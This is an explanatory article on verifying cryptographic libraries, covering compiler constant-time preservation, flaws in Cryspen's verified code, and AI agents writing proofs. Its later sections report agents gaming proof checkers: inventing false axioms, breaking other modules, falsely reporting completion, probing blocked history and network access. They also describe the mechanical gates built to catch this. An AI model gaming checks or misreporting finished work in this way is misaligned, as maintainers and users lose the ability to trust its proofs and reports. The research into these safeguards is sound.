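The constant 20159 is 2²⁶/3329 rounded to the nearest whole number, so t is close to x/3329, and dividing by 2²⁶ takes only a shift. For x = 10,000, t is 3 and r is 13, the ordinary remainder. For x = 5,000, t is 2 and r is −1,658, which is 3329 less than the ordinary remainder of 1,671. Bhargavan's contract for the function allows a negative r, since it requires that r and x be equal modulo 3329 and that r lie strictly between −3329 and 3329. Bhargavan and colleagues found the KyberSlash division leak while verifying their Rust code.

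Jasmin's developers check the source in another way, described in *The Last Mile* (2019). They add a list named `leakages` to the program's EasyCrypt model. The model adds the address to this list before each memory access and the condition at each branch. EasyCrypt then works out which inputs must be equal in two runs to guarantee equal lists, and the user only has to confirm that those inputs are all public. For `equal_early`, those inputs would include the tag, so the check would fail.

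Both methods depend on someone correctly saying which values are secret, and both examine only the source code.

### When a compiler preserves constant time

A compiler is correct in the usual sense if the compiled program gives the results that the source allows. Clang meets this standard when it adds the branch to Kyber's code, because the output is still right. Preserving constant time is a separate requirement. The compiled program must be constant-time whenever the source program is.

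Write S(p, s) for the branches and addresses that the source program reveals on public input p and secret s, and T(p, s) for those that the compiled program reveals. One way to prove preservation is to find a function g, which doesn't depend on the secret, such that

T(p, s) = g(S(p, s)).

If two secrets give the same source trace, g maps it to the same compiled trace, so the two secrets can't be distinguished from the compiled trace either. For an optimisation that deletes an unused memory read, g removes that read's address from the trace. No such g exists for Clang's compilation of Kyber. The source gives the same trace whether a secret bit is 0 or 1, but the compiled code branches on that bit and gives two different traces, and a function can't map one input to two results.

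*Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* uses functions of this kind to prove that a compiler for Bedrock2, a C-like language, preserves constant time down to RISC-V machine code. The proof also has to handle choices that the source program leaves open, such as where in memory to put a temporary buffer. These addresses appear in the trace, so the traces of two runs with the same public input can differ without leaking anything. But a compiler could also leak a secret by using it to choose an address.

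Their definition rules this out by requiring a single function that predicts the trace. Suppose a program reads a username, which it may reveal, and a passphrase, which it must keep secret. One function of the username must predict the trace for every passphrase. If each passphrase could have its own function, that function could contain the passphrase, and the condition would be worthless. Their final theorems cover several cryptographic routines and don't require trust in the compiler or in Bedrock2, only in the model of RISC-V instructions. The theorems apply only to programs that finish.

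Barthe notes that, perhaps surprisingly, existing verified compilers mostly preserve constant time even though their designers weren't aiming for it. Machine-checked proofs of this exist for Jasmin and for a slightly modified version of CompCert, the verified C compiler. This matters for HACL* because its users choose the C compiler. CompCert is the verified option, and a user who compiles the generated C with GCC or Clang instead has no proof about the timing of the binary.

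### What the Jasmin result for ML-KEM adds

*KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (Arranz-Olmos, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) extends Jasmin's compiler proof to the security of a complete scheme. The compiled program is a fast version of ML-KEM that the messaging app Signal uses. Earlier work had proved the source code correct and secure in EasyCrypt. The new proof, in Rocq, shows that the assembly keeps both properties.

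ML-KEM lets one party use another's public key to create a shared secret and a ciphertext that only the key's owner can open. Cryptographers define its security as a game:

1. The challenger generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The challenger creates a shared secret and its ciphertext. It gives the attacker the ciphertext, along with either the real secret or an unrelated random one, chosen by a coin toss.
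3. The attacker may have other ciphertexts opened, and then guesses whether the secret is real.

A random guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is

|Pr[the guess is right] − ½|.

The scheme is secure if no realistic attacker has more than a negligible advantage. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues prove that the source and the assembly produce each result with the same probability, so an attacker with an advantage against the assembly would have the same advantage against the source.

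The earlier compiler proof couldn't support this argument because it covered only programs that use no randomness and always finish. ML-KEM generates some of its numbers by rejection sampling, which almost certainly stops but has no fixed limit on attempts. The researchers therefore built a new mathematical model of Jasmin and its assembly that includes random choices and unbounded loops, and proved the compiler correct again in that model.

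The attacker in this game sees results but not timing. Barthe and colleagues' proof that Jasmin preserves constant time applies to an older version of the compiler, and nobody maintains it. For ML-KEM, the current compiler therefore has a stronger guarantee about results than about timing. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues plan to fill the gap by checking constant time on the assembly. Their proof also has a trusted base, which includes the compiler's preprocessor, its assembly printer, the model of Intel and AMD processors, and the core of Rocq.

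### One edit in libcrux

Suppose an agent replaces the Barrett reduction in a library like libcrux with `x % 3329`, which is shorter and easier to read. Tests of the function's contract and the functional proof both pass, because Rust's remainder is congruent to `x` modulo 3329 and lies between −3328 and 3328. The callers' proofs also pass, because F* checks them against the function's contract, not its code. Only the secret-independence types reject the edit, and only if `x` still has a secret type.

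The table compares this edit with four other changes.

| Change | Secret-independence types | Functional proof |
|---|---|---|
| `x % 3329` replaces the Barrett reduction | Reject it | Passes |
| The same edit, with `x` declassified first | Accept it | Passes |
| A shift by 25 places instead of 26 | Accept it | Fails: x = 10,000 gives −13,303 |
| A missing check in an unverified wrapper | Accept it | None to run |
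| A new compiler version turns a mask into a branch | Accept it | Passes |

An agent can also make a proof pass by weakening the contract. The wrong shift in the table gives −13,303, which still equals 10,000 modulo 3329 and fails only because it is out of range. If the agent deletes the range from the postcondition, the function's own proof succeeds. The proof of any caller that relies on the range should then fail, but only if the project verifies that caller. Changes to contracts and new declassifications therefore need human review even when every proof passes.

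Contracts can also protect non-arithmetic properties. Oliveira, Hülsing and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Verification of Software for Cryptographic Applications*, used hax on Sandwich, a library that sets up encrypted connections. One precondition requires the minimum protocol version passed to OpenSSL to match the user's configuration. If an edit passed an older version than the user configured, F* would reject the call even if no test covered it. F* proved all of the project's security properties in a few seconds, but people first had to write contracts for the functions involved.

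Hax extracts only the code relevant to the properties being proved, which in Sandwich was about 1,500 lines of Rust. This keeps the work manageable, but a successful run provides no evidence about edits to the rest of the library.

An edit affects the other toolchains differently. In HACL* and Fiat-Crypto, a proved process generates the C code. If an agent edits the C directly, every proof remains valid, but none applies to the edited lines. The project can catch this by regenerating the C and comparing the files. With Jasmin, the proofs about the edited source have to run again, but the compiler's proof doesn't, because it covers every valid program. A few compiler steps still run a check on every compilation. For example, an unverified program assigns variables to registers, and a verified checker confirms that the assignment is sound.

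s2n-bignum is the strictest, because its proofs describe exact bytes. Changing a single instruction breaks the existing proof even if the new code is correct and faster, and someone has to repair it. Barthe describes a way to reduce this work for Fiat-Crypto. Researchers let an automatic optimiser search for faster versions of the generated code, then used a verified checker to confirm that each version computes the same results. The optimiser can be as unreliable as it likes, since the guarantee comes from the checker.

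### Flaws outside the boundary

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) tests these guarantees with a case study of libcrux and hpke-rs, Cryspen's library for a standard method of public-key encryption. It presents thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification. Eleven were new, and nine were in unverified code.

One of the nine flaws was in how hpke-rs numbers messages. It kept the count in 32 bits, and in release builds the count returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The library would then reuse nonces, which can expose messages even if the encryption algorithm is sound. Elsewhere, the code omitted a mandatory check on X25519 results, which let an attacker make the shared secret predictable. Two parts of the library used different byte orders, which caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum protocol. Two more flaws made the ML-DSA signature checker deviate from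 its standard.

A fault in libcrux from late 2025 shows how unverified code can make verified code produce wrong results. Some ARM processors lack an instruction that the library uses for hashing, so it included a substitute. GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) reports that this unverified substitute passed the wrong arguments. The resulting hashes were wrong, so ML-KEM produced wrong shared secrets and ML-DSA produced invalid signatures. Bhargavan, who wrote the substitute, explains that the machines used for testing never ran it.

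These were errors in output that suitable tests could have exposed. A project that relies on proofs for its core algorithms still needs to test the surrounding code, including code for processors that the developers don't own.

### Flaws in the specifications and proofs

The other four vulnerabilities were in specifications and proofs, which are harder to excuse. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, from Kobeissi's company, describes three of them in detail. The simplest concerns decompression, which ML-KEM uses to turn a d-bit number y back into a number modulo 3329. The standard's formula is

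Decompress(y) = ⌊(3329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋,

where adding 2ᵈ⁻¹ makes the division round to the nearest whole number. Cryspen's specification added 1664 instead, a constant that belongs to the compression formula just above it. With d = 1, the message bits 0 and 1 should become 0 and 1665. According to the specification, they became 832 and 2,496.

The Rust code had the right formula, so users got correct results. A proof that the code matched this specification should have failed, but F* never checked it, so nobody noticed the mismatch. Developers can tell F* to admit a statement, meaning accept it without proof, and the build admitted the whole module that was supposed to prove that they matched. An agent that edited the Rust code to match the specification would have broken the code.

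The second error was in the specification of encryption, which left out a step, included in the Rust code, that converts a polynomial from one representation to another. The third was in a lemma (an intermediate statement in a proof), which gave a one-bit limit for the output of a function that returns 12-bit numbers. Other deserialisation lemmas in the file had the right limits, so this was probably a copying mistake.

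Symbolic Software traced how the false lemma survived. The build listed its module as slow to verify and, by default, accepted slow modules without checking their proofs. Nothing in the repository ever turned on full verification. The project's status page marked the module as fully verified, but a comment in the module's file gave a weaker status.

Kobeissi's fourth case is a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA. The proofs for fast Intel code used that specification as an axiom, so they depended on a false assumption.

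These errors differ from the nine in unverified code because the first two left the running program correct, so it is hard to call them vulnerabilities. They still matter for future changes, because a proof that never runs can't catch a bad edit, and with a proof against the wrong specification, the code may pass only after a bad edit.

### Cryspen's reply

In a February 2026 reply to the first reports, Cryspen co-founder Bhargavan argued that verification removes whole classes of error from large parts of a library and lets reviewers concentrate on the rest. Verification doesn't make the library free of bugs, and unverified code needs as much testing and review as it would anywhere else.

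HACL* gives this argument some support. Bhargavan reports that most of the bugs users found over nine years were in about 1,800 lines of supporting C that KaRaMeL adds, such as errors in handling byte order on processors the project didn't test. Twice the developers found mistakes in specifications and had to change the code and proofs. The large verified parts otherwise held up. On this view, nine flaws in unverified code should not surprise anyone familiar with the method.

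Bhargavan also says explicitly that a proof about F* code applies to the program that runs only if users can trust F*, KaRaMeL, the C compiler and any system libraries. For libcrux, they have to trust hax and the Rust compiler. The company writes its code to be constant-time but doesn't prove that the compiled program is, and it asks users who worry about side channels to contact it before using libcrux. The library is a pre-release, and only some of its modules are verified.

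This account is fair, and much more careful than Cryspen's earlier advertising. *Fast, constant-time, correct* (Bernstein, 2025) quoted the company's description of libcrux as "safe to use and free of bugs", and *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (Symbolic Software, 2026) mainly criticizes claims of that kind. Bhargavan acknowledges that the wording must be precise, and Cryspen has begun to revise its documentation.

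Two statements in the reply are harder to reconcile with what Symbolic Software found. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that all the code must be re-verified before Cryspen merges any pull request. Whether the first statement was wrong depends on whether a module counts as verified when the build admits its proofs. The status page listed such a module as verified, so a user who relied on that page would have been misled. The second statement can't be literally true of modules that the default build skips.

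The two companies also disagree about how the reports were handled. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and then adopted them, and that the reply didn't mention several of the most serious flaws. Bhargavan asks reviewers to work constructively and be patient while the company investigates. Cryspen's advisory, in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the faults. A blog post that sides with Kobeissi, flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, quotes Bhargavan as conceding that "we did not do great with these advisories".

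Both companies sell security expertise, so neither is neutral. But the code is public, so anyone can check the decompression formula and the build settings. Kobeissi (2026) has since criticised the hax translation as well, arguing in *Verification Facade* that verification can cover less than it appears to.

### The same test applied to Amazon

Kobeissi sorts the flaws into five types of boundary failure and finds the same types in Amazon's verified cryptography. The projects differ in how they manage these failures through documentation, running the proofs automatically, and stating clearly what the proofs cover.

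AWS, for instance, publishes a table of caveats for AWS-LC. One is that some of the supporting Coq code admits certain facts without proof. Another is that the elliptic-curve proof uses Fiat-Crypto's specification of the arithmetic, but the library runs s2n-bignum's code, which has proofs against a different specification. The overall result therefore depends on the two specifications agreeing. This gap resembles some of those in libcrux, but users can read about it before relying on the proof.

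s2n-bignum's developers are similarly open about their trusted base. HOL Light's core is about 400 lines long, and nobody since 2003 has found an error in it that would allow a false proof. The processor model is a larger risk because people wrote it by hand from the manufacturers' manuals. Every CI run therefore spends 30 minutes on eight cores executing random instructions in the model and on real hardware and comparing the results. The model leaves out speculative execution, and no proof of this kind can guarantee that the hardware takes the same time for every input.

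Moving the code to another project can also weaken the guarantee. Amazon's build compares the proved bytes with the finished file, but a project that copies the assembly source and assembles it with its own tools has no such check. The proofs also apply only when callers meet each function's preconditions, such as that two buffers don't overlap. An edit to a caller can violate a precondition without changing the proved function, and the function's proof will still pass.

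mlkem-native, an ML-KEM library in C with fast assembly routines, combines two kinds of proof. According to AWS (2026), it has 191 CBMC proofs of memory and type safety for the C code, and 36 HOL Light proofs of correctness, memory safety and constant time for the assembly. No machine-checked proof connects the two. People compare the HOL Light statements with the contracts that CBMC assumes by hand, so an agent could change what an assembly routine guarantees, update its proof, and leave the C code relying on the old guarantee while both sets of proofs pass.

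## Can agents write the proofs, and what do the proofs cover?

Coding agents can now write machine-checked proofs about real software, including a cryptographic library that took a human team months to verify. Most of these proofs cover what a program outputs or whether it can crash, but not its timing. An agent's report that it has finished a proof is also unreliable, because the agent may have satisfied the proof checker without proving the intended statement.

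### What a proof checker accepts

A proof checker rejects invalid steps, but it accepts axioms without proof, so an agent that can add axioms can prove almost anything. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and force the agent to try again. This argument holds for the steps of a proof but not for axioms the agent adds.

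Verus, a verifier for Rust, shows how this can happen. The programmer writes a function's precondition after the word `requires` and its postcondition after `ensures`, and Verus uses an automatic solver to check that the code and proofs meet them. As in F*, a programmer can admit a statement whose proof is unfinished, here with the command `admit()`. An axiom is a statement that stays admitted for good. An agent stuck on a proof about sorting could write

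```rust
proof fn axiom_sorted(list: Seq<int>)
    ensures sorted(list)
{ admit(); }
```

This asserts that every list is sorted. Verus would then accept any proof that needs a sorted list and cites this axiom.

### Eleven invented axioms

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, which runs the coding agent Claude Code in a loop with Verus. The researchers developed it on curve25519-dalek, a Rust elliptic-curve cryptography library that Signal uses. For the first campaign, they took a version of the library that people had already verified and replaced every proof with `admit()`, which left 1,178 statements to prove.

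The agent had three rules. It could not change the specification it was proving, add axioms, or break proofs in other modules. After 24 runs, 52.2 hours and $1,452, it reported success on 97.1% of the library's proof conditions. An audit of the whole library then found 16 false successes:

- Eleven proofs relied on axioms that the agent had invented. Ten of those axioms were false. One stated that any bytes at all are the correct compressed form of any point on the curve.
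- Five proofs worked in their own module but broke proofs in others.

Sixteen may seem few among more than a thousand, but a false axiom can make every theorem that depends on it worthless.

Sun and colleagues traced the inventions to long sessions, in which the agent kept rereading a growing record of its own work. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all eleven statements for $45, so lack of ability wasn't the main cause.

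### Why checks held where instructions failed

A program checked one of the three rules, the ban on changing the specification, by comparing the files after every round. That rule held for all 451 rounds. The agent broke the other two rules, which appeared only in the prompt.

An instruction in a prompt is one of many influences on what the model writes next. After hours of work, the session also contains failed attempts, error messages and a strong indication that success means getting Verus to accept the file, which an invented axiom achieves. A mechanical check examines only the resulting files, so it works the same way however long the session has run and whatever the agent reports. With the check in place, inventing an axiom no longer brings the agent closer to finishing.

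CryptoProver's final version has eight such checks, which the researchers call gates.

| Gate | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Open statements | A round that leaves as many admitted statements as before |
| Axioms | Any axiom that didn't exist at the start |
| Specification | Any change to the specification under proof |
| Other modules | An edit after which a changed file, or the surrounding part of the library, no longer verifies |
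| Tools | Edits to the verifier's settings or to CryptoProver itself |
| Frozen files | Edits outside the task |
| Forbidden commands | Other ways to make Verus skip a proof |
| History | Reading source code from version control, where an earlier proof might survive |

The axiom gate compares only names, so an agent could get past it by changing an axiom's statement and keeping its name. CryptoProver prevents this by also freezing the files that contain the axioms. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the gates catch only the tricks they were written to detect.

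During early trials, none of which completed the task, the gates stopped the agent from weakening a specification and from editing the verifier. In another case, the whole library verified, but only after the agent had changed a frozen file. CryptoProver undid the change, and the agent succeeded without it in the next round.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same task and written rules, but without the gates, the special tools or the controlling loop. It stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117 and reported that it had finished, but five compiler errors and two verification errors remained. The agent had checked individual modules but exited before a check of the whole library finished. It had also tried 38 times to search the project's history and five times to fetch something over the network, but the researchers had blocked both.

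This comparison supports using gates but doesn't isolate their effect. It relies on a single run without gates, and that run also lacked CryptoProver's search tools and fresh session for each attempt.

Another experiment shows why the final check must cover the whole library. The researchers divided a file of 23 lemmas among four parallel groups, which worked separately and proved 11 of the lemmas. When the researchers combined the proofs, Verus rejected the file because some of them relied on each other in a circle. Each group's result had looked sound because Verus lets a proof use another lemma's statement before that lemma has been proved.

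### What CryptoProver proved

In the main experiment, the agent also had to write the intermediate specifications between the public functions and the basic arithmetic. People supplied the rest and kept it fixed:

- the Rust code itself
- the contracts of the public functions
- the definitions used in those contracts
- a trusted library of arithmetic facts and axioms

The proofs limit the risk of letting an agent write intermediate specifications. If a specification is too weak, a later proof that needs it will fail, because the public contracts can't change. If it is false, the agent can't prove it. In one case, the agent wrote a false statement about numbers modulo p because it left out the requirement that they be in standard form. A counterexample used p + 1, which is another way to write 1, and the agent then corrected the statement.

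With Claude Fable 5, CryptoProver completed the work in 11.4 hours for $466.99. A fresh installation of Verus reported 2,031 successful checks and no errors. The only remaining unproved statements were 48 axioms, all in the trusted library from the start. CryptoProver also finished with Claude Opus 4.8, taking 62.3 hours and costing $856.55.

The library's original verification took three people five months, but that isn't directly comparable to the 11.4 hours, which exclude the work of writing the contracts and trusted library, dividing up the task and choosing the order of the proofs. The five months are also calendar time, not hours worked.

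The second library was RustCrypto's implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher, which nobody had verified before. People first wrote a formal version of the published standard. CryptoProver with Opus 4.8 then proved that the code matches this version, taking a single 15-minute round costing $4.14. The proof covers the portable version of the code, not the versions that use SIMD instructions. Sun and colleagues warn that they chose both libraries because each suited the method, so results on an unfamiliar library may be worse.

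A library that agents keep editing needs proofs that people or agents can repair, and CryptoProver's may be hard to fix. In a separate run, Opus 4.8 filled in 1,430 of 1,433 missing proofs across the whole library. Its proofs were shorter than the human ones but relied on the solver to handle complicated arithmetic in a single step 409 times, compared with 92 in the human version. After an edit, such a step may fail because the solver runs out of resources, without showing which part of the argument broke. The human proofs use many small steps, so it is easier to see where one fails.

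The researchers state plainly that their result doesn't cover constant-time execution or other side channels. They also didn't prove that the contracts are adequate.

A similar division of labour has worked for memory safety. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents took 1,595 sessions to verify 22 functions of a C library that unpacks compressed files. People controlled the specifications, and Rocq checked the proofs.

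### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. They avoided writing a specification for each library by reusing its fuzz harnesses, which are small programs that pass a fuzzer's generated inputs to the library. As Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain, the method has five steps:

1. The system compiles the library and one harness into a single program for RISC-V processors. For C and C++ code it includes sanitizers.
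2. It combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux to generate a theorem. The theorem states that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no memory error or failed assertion.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq.
4. Rocq's small core checks the proof.
5. If Claude finds a real bug instead, it repairs the library, and the system generates a new theorem for the repaired program.

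The work took a few weeks and covered 239 harnesses, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) calls entry points. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines, typically about 600,000 per program. Nobody has to read them, because Rocq checks them. But Lim and colleagues list the number of tokens needed to generate such proofs among the things that still need to improve.

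Claude also found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, far larger than a fuzzer usually tries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the example of a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. It adds that Claude proved the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format, which is a much stronger claim than that the code doesn't crash.

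Letting the agent repair the code gives it a new way to cheat. It could make the theorem easy to prove by removing the difficult code, since a program that ignores its input and exits never crashes. The system therefore penalises repairs, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and logs every repair for an audit. A ban on changing the code would be a stronger safeguard, but it would also prevent genuine repairs. Anthropic's published proofs are for programs that needed no repairs, so they avoid this problem.

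The theorem applies to a single-threaded RISC-V program with a fixed memory budget. Most people run these libraries on Intel, AMD or ARM processors, normally without sanitizers, so the proof doesn't cover the program they use. It does give good reason to think that the source code handles memory correctly in the tested use, but it doesn't rule out errors that another compiler or processor might introduce.

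The theorem also doesn't restrict how long the program takes to exit. A harness that calls `equal_early`, the leaky tag comparison from the first section, on valid 16-byte tags would never crash, so Claude could prove the theorem for that harness without finding the timing leak.

### One way of calling a library

A fuzz harness usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order, and the proof covers only that order. Lim and colleagues illustrate the danger with a small library that reads data in pieces. Simplified, its reading function contains these lines:

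```c
if (len > total)
    len = total;               /* should be total - pos */
memcpy(buf, data + pos, len);
pos += len;
```

`total` is the amount of data, `pos` is how much the program has already read, and `len` is how much it requests next. The harness reads once, when `pos` is 0, so the limit is correct and a no-crash proof succeeds for every input.

A normal program might read 40 bytes at a time from 64 bytes of data. The first read is fine. The second read starts at position 40. Because 40 is less than `total`, the function copies another 40 bytes, up to position 80, which is 16 bytes past the end of the data. If a coding agent introduced this mistake while tidying the function, the proof would still pass when the project reran it on the new code.

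Lim and colleagues propose writing harnesses specifically for proofs. Each harness treats its input as a list of instructions, such as "open, read 40, read 40, close", and carries out any sequence that the library's rules allow. One theorem about the harness then covers every program that uses the library correctly. They had agents build these harnesses for 29 libraries, checked them by hand and released them as a challenge to others.

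These theorems will be harder to prove, because the proofs must cover call sequences of any length and all the state the library keeps between calls. People also have to trust the harness's definition of correct use. If it wrongly excludes a legal sequence, a bug in that sequence stays hidden.

### Signal's machine code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied agents to the core of Signal's encryption. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) introduce the system, AlphaProof Code, in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*. Its agents wrote proofs in Lean that reach down to the machine instructions. Kohli and Chaudhuri report more than three million lines of proof, while press reports say six million or more. Schock (2026) writes in *AlphaProof Code* that the agents needed four weeks.

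The proofs don't cover all of Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes the verified program as a harness for one-to-one sessions and messages, which uses only part of Signal's library. Flaws could therefore remain in the rest of the library or in how the app calls it.

People decided what the agents should prove. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) says the code meets the security properties that the team specified. These specifications are part of the trusted base, which is everything a proof assumes without proving. As with any Lean proof about machine code, the base also includes the processor model and Lean's checker. Schock reports that people had to review only about 1% of the code base. If this refers to the Lean code, that is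 still tens of thousands of lines.

DeepMind tested the specifications by reintroducing two previously fixed bugs in a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the system proved that the copy was insecure. This is useful evidence because a specification that was too weak might have allowed the bugs, but it shows only that the specifications exclude those two.

A proof about machine instructions could cover timing, since every branch and memory address is visible at that level, but only if the theorem includes them. The announcement's summary refers to Signal's "core cryptographic protections" and doesn't mention constant time, so we can't conclude from it that the program is free of timing leaks.

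### A proof for one Intel-type processor

The security company Zellic and its partner V12 are working on formal verification of compiled programs for x86, the processor type that most servers and PCs use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about a complete run of a 64-bit x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind for a program that includes glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Experts guided language models through the work, which began in September 2026.

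The x86 instruction set is larger than RISC-V's, and glibc is more complicated than the small C library in Anthropic and Theorem's programs. For example, glibc compares strings before a program's own code begins. On the processor Zellic used, the routine for this has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the small library's RISC-V version has 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

glibc also chooses its routines to suit the processor, so the theorem assumes one specific processor model. It further assumes that Linux never refuses certain requests for memory and that nothing outside interferes with the program. The theorem states that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way, and it limits what the program may write along the way. It allows a crash during glibc's start-up. It doesn't cover timing.

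### A buffer overflow beneath verified code

Proofs about source code assume that everything underneath works. kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested this assumption on lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems says that for any data smaller than 1 GB,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

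kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation, so that the code's verified status wouldn't discourage the search, and had a Claude agent attack what was left. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, and they made 105 million attempts. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Lean deserves some of the credit for this, because it is a memory-safe language even for programs without theorems.

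The fuzzers did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because it needs 24 bytes for its own records. Sizes are 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. For the largest possible n, the calculation gives

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 23 (mod 2⁶⁴).

The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes but treats them as room for n bytes, so reading a file into that space can write past the end of the reserved memory. The bug affected every version of Lean up to April 2026, and a fix was awaiting approval when kirancodes wrote about it.

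The theorem was still true. In Lean's logic, data is a sequence of bytes, with no memory to allocate and no arithmetic that wraps around, so the theorem cannot cover errors in how the runtime represents that sequence.

A second flaw was in code without any theorems. lean-zip's archive reader did not check the size stated in a file before trying to reserve that much memory, so a tiny file could crash the program. A specification for the archive reader could have ruled this out. Ruling out the overflow would have required verifying the runtime as well.

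Proofs about complete machine-code programs do include the runtime, because it is part of the program. A proof using Anthropic and Theorem's approach would therefore have had to account for the faulty calculation if the program could reach it. People then have to trust only the model of the processor and operating system. That is still a lot to trust, but they can test one model thoroughly and use it for many programs.

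### Faster programs with equal outputs

Speeding up existing code is a common job for coding agents, and it is also where a correct proof can most easily allow a timing leak. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, have an agent write a faster version f′ of a function f, together with a Lean proof that

f(x) = f′(x) for every input x.

The old code serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. The proof also stops agents from gaining speed by breaking the program in cases the tests don't cover. An audit cited by Ye and colleagues found errors in 39.5% of the GPU programs that one test-based optimiser had accepted.

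Agents produced faster versions with proofs for 156 of 189 small functions. The median speed-up was about 12%, but some were much larger. For a function that finds the longest increasing sequence in a list, the agent replaced a search through all combinations with a table of partial results, which made the function more than 4,000 times as fast.

The researchers also had agents translate 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean, because few real applications are written in it. They tested the translations but did not prove them correct. Agents then proved and installed 92 faster functions, which made the applications faster in 47 of 51 trials. The average speedup across all 51 trials was about 12%.

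Some of these improvements were fast paths, which handle common inputs with quicker code. Suppose g is a faster function that is correct only when a condition P holds. The agent can combine the two:

h(x) = g(x) if P(x) is true, and f(x) otherwise.

If the agent proves that f(x) = g(x) whenever P(x) is true, then a program h that runs g when P(x) is true and f otherwise returns the same output as f on every input. But h has to branch on P(x), and the two paths take different amounts of time. If x includes a secret, the running time reveals whether P(x) is true.

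Multiplication by a secret number s is a simple example. The result is always 0 when s is 0, so an agent can add a check that returns 0 immediately in that case and prove the new function equal to the old one. If the multiplication takes 100 steps and the check takes one, the program takes about one step when s is 0 and 101 when it isn't. The door opener that Ganz and colleagues studied had this shortcut in its AES code.

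The tag comparison is an even clearer case. `equal_fixed` and `equal_early` always return the same answer, so it is easy to prove them equal, and `equal_early` is usually much faster. An agent whose goal is the fastest function with an equality proof should therefore choose `equal_early`, the version that leaks. The proof would be correct, and it would make the change look more trustworthy than passing tests could.

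Lean treats two functions as equal if they give the same results for the same inputs, and anything proved about a function holds for every function equal to it. `equal_fixed` and `equal_early` are equal in this sense, so no theorem about the functions themselves can be true of one and false of the other. This does no harm in code that handles no secrets, but cryptographic code needs a theorem about how the program runs.

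The table compares the stated properties.

| Project | What the theorem states | What it applies to | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoProver | Functions meet their contracts | Rust source code | Not covered |
| Anthropic and Theorem | No crash, memory error or failed assertion on inputs under 64 MB | RISC-V programs built from fuzz harnesses | Not covered |
| AlphaProof Code | Security properties chosen by the team | Machine code of a Signal harness | Not mentioned in the summary |
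| Zellic and V12 | How a run ends and what it may write | An x86 program on one processor model | Not covered |
| lean-zip | Decompression reverses compression | Lean code | Not covered |
| Verified optimisation | Old and new functions give equal results | Lean code | Not covered |

The theorem would have to include what an attacker can observe to cover timing. The condition used for verified compilers, which requires only that the old program's observations determine the new program's, fits better than requiring both programs to produce identical branches and addresses. The stricter requirement would rule out almost any speed-up. A quicker way of adding up the bytes in `equal_fixed` could meet the compiler condition, but `equal_early` could not, because its observations depend on the tag and those of `equal_fixed` don't.

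Amazon's s2n-bignum already includes proofs that machine code runs in constant time. An agent could try to prove the same kind of theorem, provided people choose which values are secret and a mechanical check prevents the agent from changing that choice.
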